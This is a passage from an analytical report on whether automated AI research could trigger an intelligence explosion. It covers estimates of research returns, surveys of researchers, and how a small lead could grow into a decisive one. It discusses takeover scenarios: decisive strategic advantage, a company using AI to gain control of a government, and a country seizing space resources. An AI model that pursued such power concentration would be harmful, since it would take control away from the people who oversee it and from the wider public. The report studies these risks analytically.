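To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times. The efficiency returns fell between 0.45 and 2.52 in 95 per cent of draws, and the capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. The median capability return was 2.01, lower than the main estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for *k* and *σ* extend further down than up.

Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition held in 7 per cent, and neither held in 7 per cent. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of the draws, so Tadepalli concludes that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

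Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. The main estimate for efficiency also lies almost exactly at the threshold, so roughly half the draws meet that condition however uncertain the estimate is.

The model also omits the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. The model includes AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency, and it omits the complete automation of research. Both factors could make an explosion more likely than the simulations suggest.

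Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues disagree less than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether feedback is strong enough at the current level of automation, while Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually become strong enough if present trends in capability and efficiency continued. Feedback could be about half as strong as it needs to be today and still be on course to cross the threshold.

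### Published estimates of the returns to research

Tadepalli compares his efficiency returns with earlier estimates of *r*. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) studied language models and computer vision. The table also includes Forethought's estimate and the range that Eth and Davidson gave.

| Source | What they measured | Main estimate | Range |
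|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI, combined with training data | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

Most of the main estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates differ partly because they cover different fields. Chess programmers had been refining their methods for decades, while research on large language models is young and may still have many easy improvements left. The language-model estimate seems the most relevant for predicting what happens when AI does AI research, though it comes from years in which people did nearly all the work.

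The estimates also depend on what counts as research effort. If software efficiency triples each year and the number of researchers grows 2.4-fold, *r* is about 1.25, which is above the threshold. If a broader measure that includes computing power for experiments grows fourfold, the same software progress gives an *r* of 0.79, below the threshold.

Researchers disagree even more about the rate of software progress. Tadepalli combines four growth rates. The falling price of running freely downloadable models at a fixed score on hard science questions implies a rate of 1.17 a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Studies of training compute give 0.99 for language models and 0.92 for computer vision. The fourth rate is only 0.09 because it excludes improvements whose benefit depends on model size. The efficiency returns would be 1.36 with the highest rate and 0.10 with the lowest.

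In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24 per cent for knowing the other five inputs together. Both conditions held in 85 per cent of the draws where efficiency progress was in the fastest fifth, and in none where it was in the slowest fifth.

### What AI researchers expect

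For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, though 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

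Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI's inability to produce ideas that change a whole field. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and many expected deciding to be harder to automate. Two thought the main difficulty was recognising good ideas, since AI can already produce plenty of them.

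The interviewees also disagreed about whether there is a threshold. One company researcher described a "bootstrapping level" that AI would reach when it could reliably judge its own answers, after which human time would no longer limit progress. Another participant rejected this "all or nothing view" and expected change to be "much more gradual". A model's ability to judge its own work could improve gradually, so the disagreement is partly about whether people would still be needed until that ability was nearly perfect.

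These opinions are hard to weigh. People at the companies have seen more of the recent progress first-hand, but the companies have to impress investors, and they attract people who believe in rapid progress. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards scepticism. The sample was small and not random, as only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviews are also more than a year old. One participant thought it might take another five doublings to reach a time horizon of 40 hours, but recent models can already finish tasks of about that length.

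Other forecasts concern different events. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware and software, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a goal it could reach without crossing the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

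### Could anyone detect a crossing?

The pace of progress is unlikely to change suddenly when AI research crosses the threshold. In Burtsev's model, the growth rate of a small gain's effect rises smoothly through zero as the reproduction number passes 1. Suppose research gets harder at a rate of 100 per cent a year, and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research. The effect of a small extra gain then shrinks by about 3 per cent a year if the reproduction number is 0.95, and grows by about 3 per cent a year, taking some 20 years to double, if it is 1.05. This difference is too small to see in benchmark scores.

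Rapid progress does not prove that AI research has crossed the threshold either, because extra staff and computing power can also produce it. Epoch AI's method for detecting changes of pace also often finds accelerations that did not happen.

Ord showed that measurements of the feedback over a limited period, even good ones, can neither confirm nor rule out a later explosion. Growth spurts and narrow acceleration could each put the feedback above the threshold for a time without leading to one.

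Researchers could still learn much more about where the feedback stands and which way it is moving. Cunningham and colleagues, Tadepalli and Burtsev suggest several kinds of data that would help, most of which only the AI companies can provide:

- the computing power that companies have used to train their models since 2024, and the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance, which would show how fast software efficiency is growing;
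- how research spending divides between people, experiments, data and AI agents, and how fast each part is growing;
- how much each new model raises research productivity compared with the model before it;
- what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how many of these advances reach the next model;
- how long an improvement takes to produce a better successor that is itself doing research;
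- how much faster research would go with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both, which companies could estimate by surveying their managers;
- how far one company's improvements speed up research at others.

The effect of each new model on research is the least certain part of Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. A company could measure it by randomly assigning an older or a newer model to similar research projects. If the models were one index point apart and output typically varied by a factor of two between projects, telling a 15 per cent gain from a 9 per cent gain would take about 2,100 projects with each model. If the models were ten points apart, the difference would accumulate, and about 21 projects with each would be enough. This smaller experiment would give only an average over the ten points, so the company would have to repeat it with newer pairs of models to see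 whether the feedback was getting stronger.

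## Would a small lead in AI research grow into a large one?

A company that measured the feedback in its own research would still not know whether it was leaving its rivals behind, because their models speed up their research too. Suppose two companies follow the same growth equation, d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*p*, and one starts with 10 per cent more capability. In percentage terms, the leader then grows faster than the follower if *p* is above 1, equally fast if *p* is 1, and more slowly if *p* is below 1. If the follower starts out growing at 100 per cent a year, the leader's capability divided by the follower's changes as follows:

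| Years | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 1.5 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.51 |
| 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 3.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | about 210 |

In all three columns the follower starts about five weeks behind the leader and stays that far behind, because both companies follow the same growth curve. The ratio between their levels is the factor by which the leader grew in those five weeks, so it widens only if growth speeds up.

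A company's percentage lead grows when *p* is above 1 and shrinks when *p* is below 1, but it changes slowly when *p* is close to 1. With *p* = 1.1, a lead of 10 per cent becomes 21 per cent by the time the follower's capability has risen about 1,000-fold. With *p* = 0.9, it shrinks to 5 per cent over the same range.

### The same delay at a faster pace

A large gap can also open without any threshold. Suppose software efficiency triples each year at the present pace of research. The leader's software is then 3^0.25, or about 1.3, times as efficient as that of a company three months behind. If research runs ten times faster and the company is still three months behind, the ratio is 3^2.5, or about 16.

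| Pace of research | One month behind | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 times faster | 1.3 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 10 times faster | 2.5 | 16 | 243 |

The gap opens because the leader speeds up first. For three months it works at ten times the old pace while the follower remains at the old pace. Once both have sped up, the ratio between them stays at 16 even if growth is only exponential.

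Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) compares the way a small lead can grow to cyclists riding 30 seconds apart. When the leader reaches a downhill stretch, the same 30 seconds covers more road. The essay applies this idea to countries. In its central scenario, developing countries automate their economies ten years after the richest ones, and by the end of the transition their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

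By the same reasoning, a gap can also shrink. If research returns to its old pace after a growth spurt, the leader slows down first, and three months later the ratio is back to 1.3. The larger lead lasts only while research stays fast, unless the leader uses it to gain something permanent.

### A head start or more chips?

These examples give both companies the same resources, but a lasting advantage in computing power can matter more than a head start. In the model where AI does all the research on fixed hardware, if the returns to research, *r*, are below 1, a company with *m* times as many chips as its rival eventually has software that is *m*^(*r*/(1−*r*)) times as efficient as its rival's. With twice the chips, that is 2 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5, 16 times if *r* is 0.8, and 512 times if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the ratio grows without limit.

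So a company can build up a very large lead while self-improvement is fading out, but this takes a long time. With *r* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5, the ratio is only 4.4 by the time the weaker company's software is 1,000 times more efficient. The formula also assumes that the companies never learn from each other.

According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China.

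### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether one project could pull away

The best-known argument about leads in AI took place in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts. They debated again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains both exchanges ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly).

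Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools often improve each other in bursts, but the bursts usually end quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

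The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools had not made it dramatically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

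Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the important factor was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own next round of work. A mouse makes a programmer's work easier but does little to improve the thinking behind the next invention. An AI system that improves AI improves that thinking directly, so its gains could compound inside one project before anyone else had time to contribute.

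Hanson listed conditions that widen the best competitor's lead, such as early wins that make later ones more likely, or a design whose quality depends on a few crucial choices. He also listed conditions that narrow it, such as leaks, shared standards and companies that need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. They still disagreed about which conditions would matter most for AI. Hanson pointed out that one early form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals, whereas farming and industry spread much more evenly, mainly because information had become easier to copy.

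So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. Many organisations have contributed techniques, and several leading companies have remained close in capability. But this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because his argument is about what happens once AI does much of the research, and models have only recently begun to do so.

### Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff

Christiano made the most influential case for the gradual view in 2018. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. Before any AI is extremely good at improving AI, there should be one that is mediocre at it and then one that is fairly good. The fairly good one would already transform the economy and give its owners military capabilities almost as great as the later system's. On this view, a project that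 builds an extremely capable system will face rivals who have had strong AI for some time.

Christiano made this testable by predicting that the world economy would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Growth would therefore average about 19 per cent a year for four years before it reached 100 per cent in one year. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarises a later debate between him and Yudkowsky.

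A technology does not always have useful but worse versions before a good one. A fission bomb does nothing useful until every essential part works. Few people were working on powered flight before the Wright brothers, so a small team could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. Too many people work on AI for a small team to have much chance to do the same, but nobody can rule out an AI ability that depends on several missing parts at once.

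In 2021 Yudkowsky made a different objection. He argued that a weaker system might exist but have little effect because its results didn't persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on a larger version. Investment would then jump suddenly when a later system's results did. This objection is somewhat weaker now that companies spend far more than that on AI before seeing any particular result.

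Even if Christiano is right, his argument limits only one source of a large lead, in which one developer suddenly gains an ability that nobody else has. Rivals with slightly worse systems can still fall far behind in capability if everyone's research accelerates and the time lag between them stays the same.

### Can someone gain a decisive lead without a jump?

"Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to let its holder take over the world. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued that even a gradual takeoff could give someone such an advantage. He supposed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. If a 30-year lead was enough to dominate the world during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years might be enough with AI. Leads of that length are fairly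 common between technology companies.

He later found a serious mistake in this argument, and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 ideas its rival lacks, and the rival would need three months to find them. If new tools make everyone ten times faster, the rival needs only nine days. To stay three months ahead, the company would have to keep 1,000 ideas to itself.

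Kokotajlo compares two AI companies to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. The same happens to two companies if each one's progress depends only on its own discoveries. Discoveries that everyone can use are like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90 per cent of the acceleration, the lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks greatly in time.

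The source of the acceleration therefore matters as much as its size. If each company speeds up only when its own models improve, a three-month delay can turn into a 16-fold gap. If the leader sells its best model and the follower uses it for research, both speed up together, so the delay shrinks to nine days and the gap stays at about 1.3-fold.

Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible if a single company did a large share of the important research, perhaps 30 per cent at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He reports that Christiano agreed that a major country, though not a company, could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to defeat a government if it could gain control of one, for example by using AI to lobby.

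Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a country could gain such an advantage through economic growth alone. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow by the same percentage, the ratio stays the same. If larger economies grow faster in percentage terms, the largest could eventually produce nearly all of the world's output.

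Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To prevent that, the leader would need more than half of world output, alone or with its allies. Forethought considers that plausible because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to the others, its share would be about 70 per cent.

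But the leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, and Forethought is much less confident that it could. Most factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI systems would earn the most by telling, say, German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave both the robots and the knowledge of how to make them in Germany. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. A country that was far ahead for a time could make its lead permanent by seizing resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

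A single company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. If it had $1 trillion of machinery that could double every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought first estimated that machinery would double only about once a year after AI reached human level. It later judged faster doubling more plausible after an explosion in software, but still considered the scenario unlikely.

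### How followers keep up

According to Burtsev, AI companies learn from one another through published research, shared software, researchers who change employers, common infrastructure and access to the same models. These channels may narrow the gap between companies, but they can also strengthen the feedback in the industry as a whole, which may make all of the companies faster.

A small hint can sometimes be enough for rivals to copy an advance. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that results improved as the model used more computing power for each answer. Forethought believes that the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. When a company sells access to a model, rivals can also train their own models on its answers, a method known as distillation.

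American companies and government agencies increased their efforts against distillation in the second half of 2026. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro that October, and *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), by the Chinese commentator She Zongming, argues that the model's success disproves the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on copying. He accepts that distillation can help a follower catch up, but not take the lead. The release is good evidence that a strong follower can still improve when copying becomes harder. It doesn't show how much faster Moonshot would have improved without the restrictions, and the company could still have benefited from answers collected earlier.

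Secrecy also hurts the leader, because a company that keeps its best model to itself loses revenue it could have spent on chips. Rivals that sell their models may then overtake it. On the other hand, a company known to be ahead can attract researchers and investors more easily, and it can lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

How much copying limits the gap depends on how long copying takes. A rival that can copy every discovery within three months never falls more than three months behind, but a three-month lag could mean a 16-fold difference once research is ten times faster. A reader of Kokotajlo's review raised this point, suggesting that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research because they depend on people and institutions. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it would be enough to preserve a lead.

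Automation could even slow copying. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI does all the research, no people will know the important secrets, so there will be nobody to bribe or recruit. The commenter also expects AI systems to be easier to keep from leaking than a whole industry of people. That would remove two of the main ways secrets spread today, leaks and job changes. But this depends on the company controlling its AI systems and protecting the files that contain them. A thief who copied those files would get the entire workforce at once.

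### How far apart developers are now

The leading companies score close together on public tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174.

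Researchers have more carefully measured how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes a model's score on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

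These figures depend on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the figure has risen by one every day since and will keep rising until a better open model appears. Several earlier models started at similar distances, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days in 2025. These examples show little sign that the gap is steadily widening or closing.

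Other measurements of general ability show a similar delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The delay is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a delay of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

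The measured gap can depend as much on the choice of test as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, or the questions may end up in the training data. Either would make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

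The largest uncertainty is about the models companies have not released. The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for five months before release, while the follower releases its model after one month. If the follower's public release comes three months after the leader's, the follower is seven months behind internally.

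The relevant models for research are the ones labs use internally. If software efficiency triples each year, a delay of seven months instead of three raises the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's only from 1.3 to 1.9 at today's pace. If research were ten times faster, the same difference in delay would raise the ratio from about 16 to about 600.
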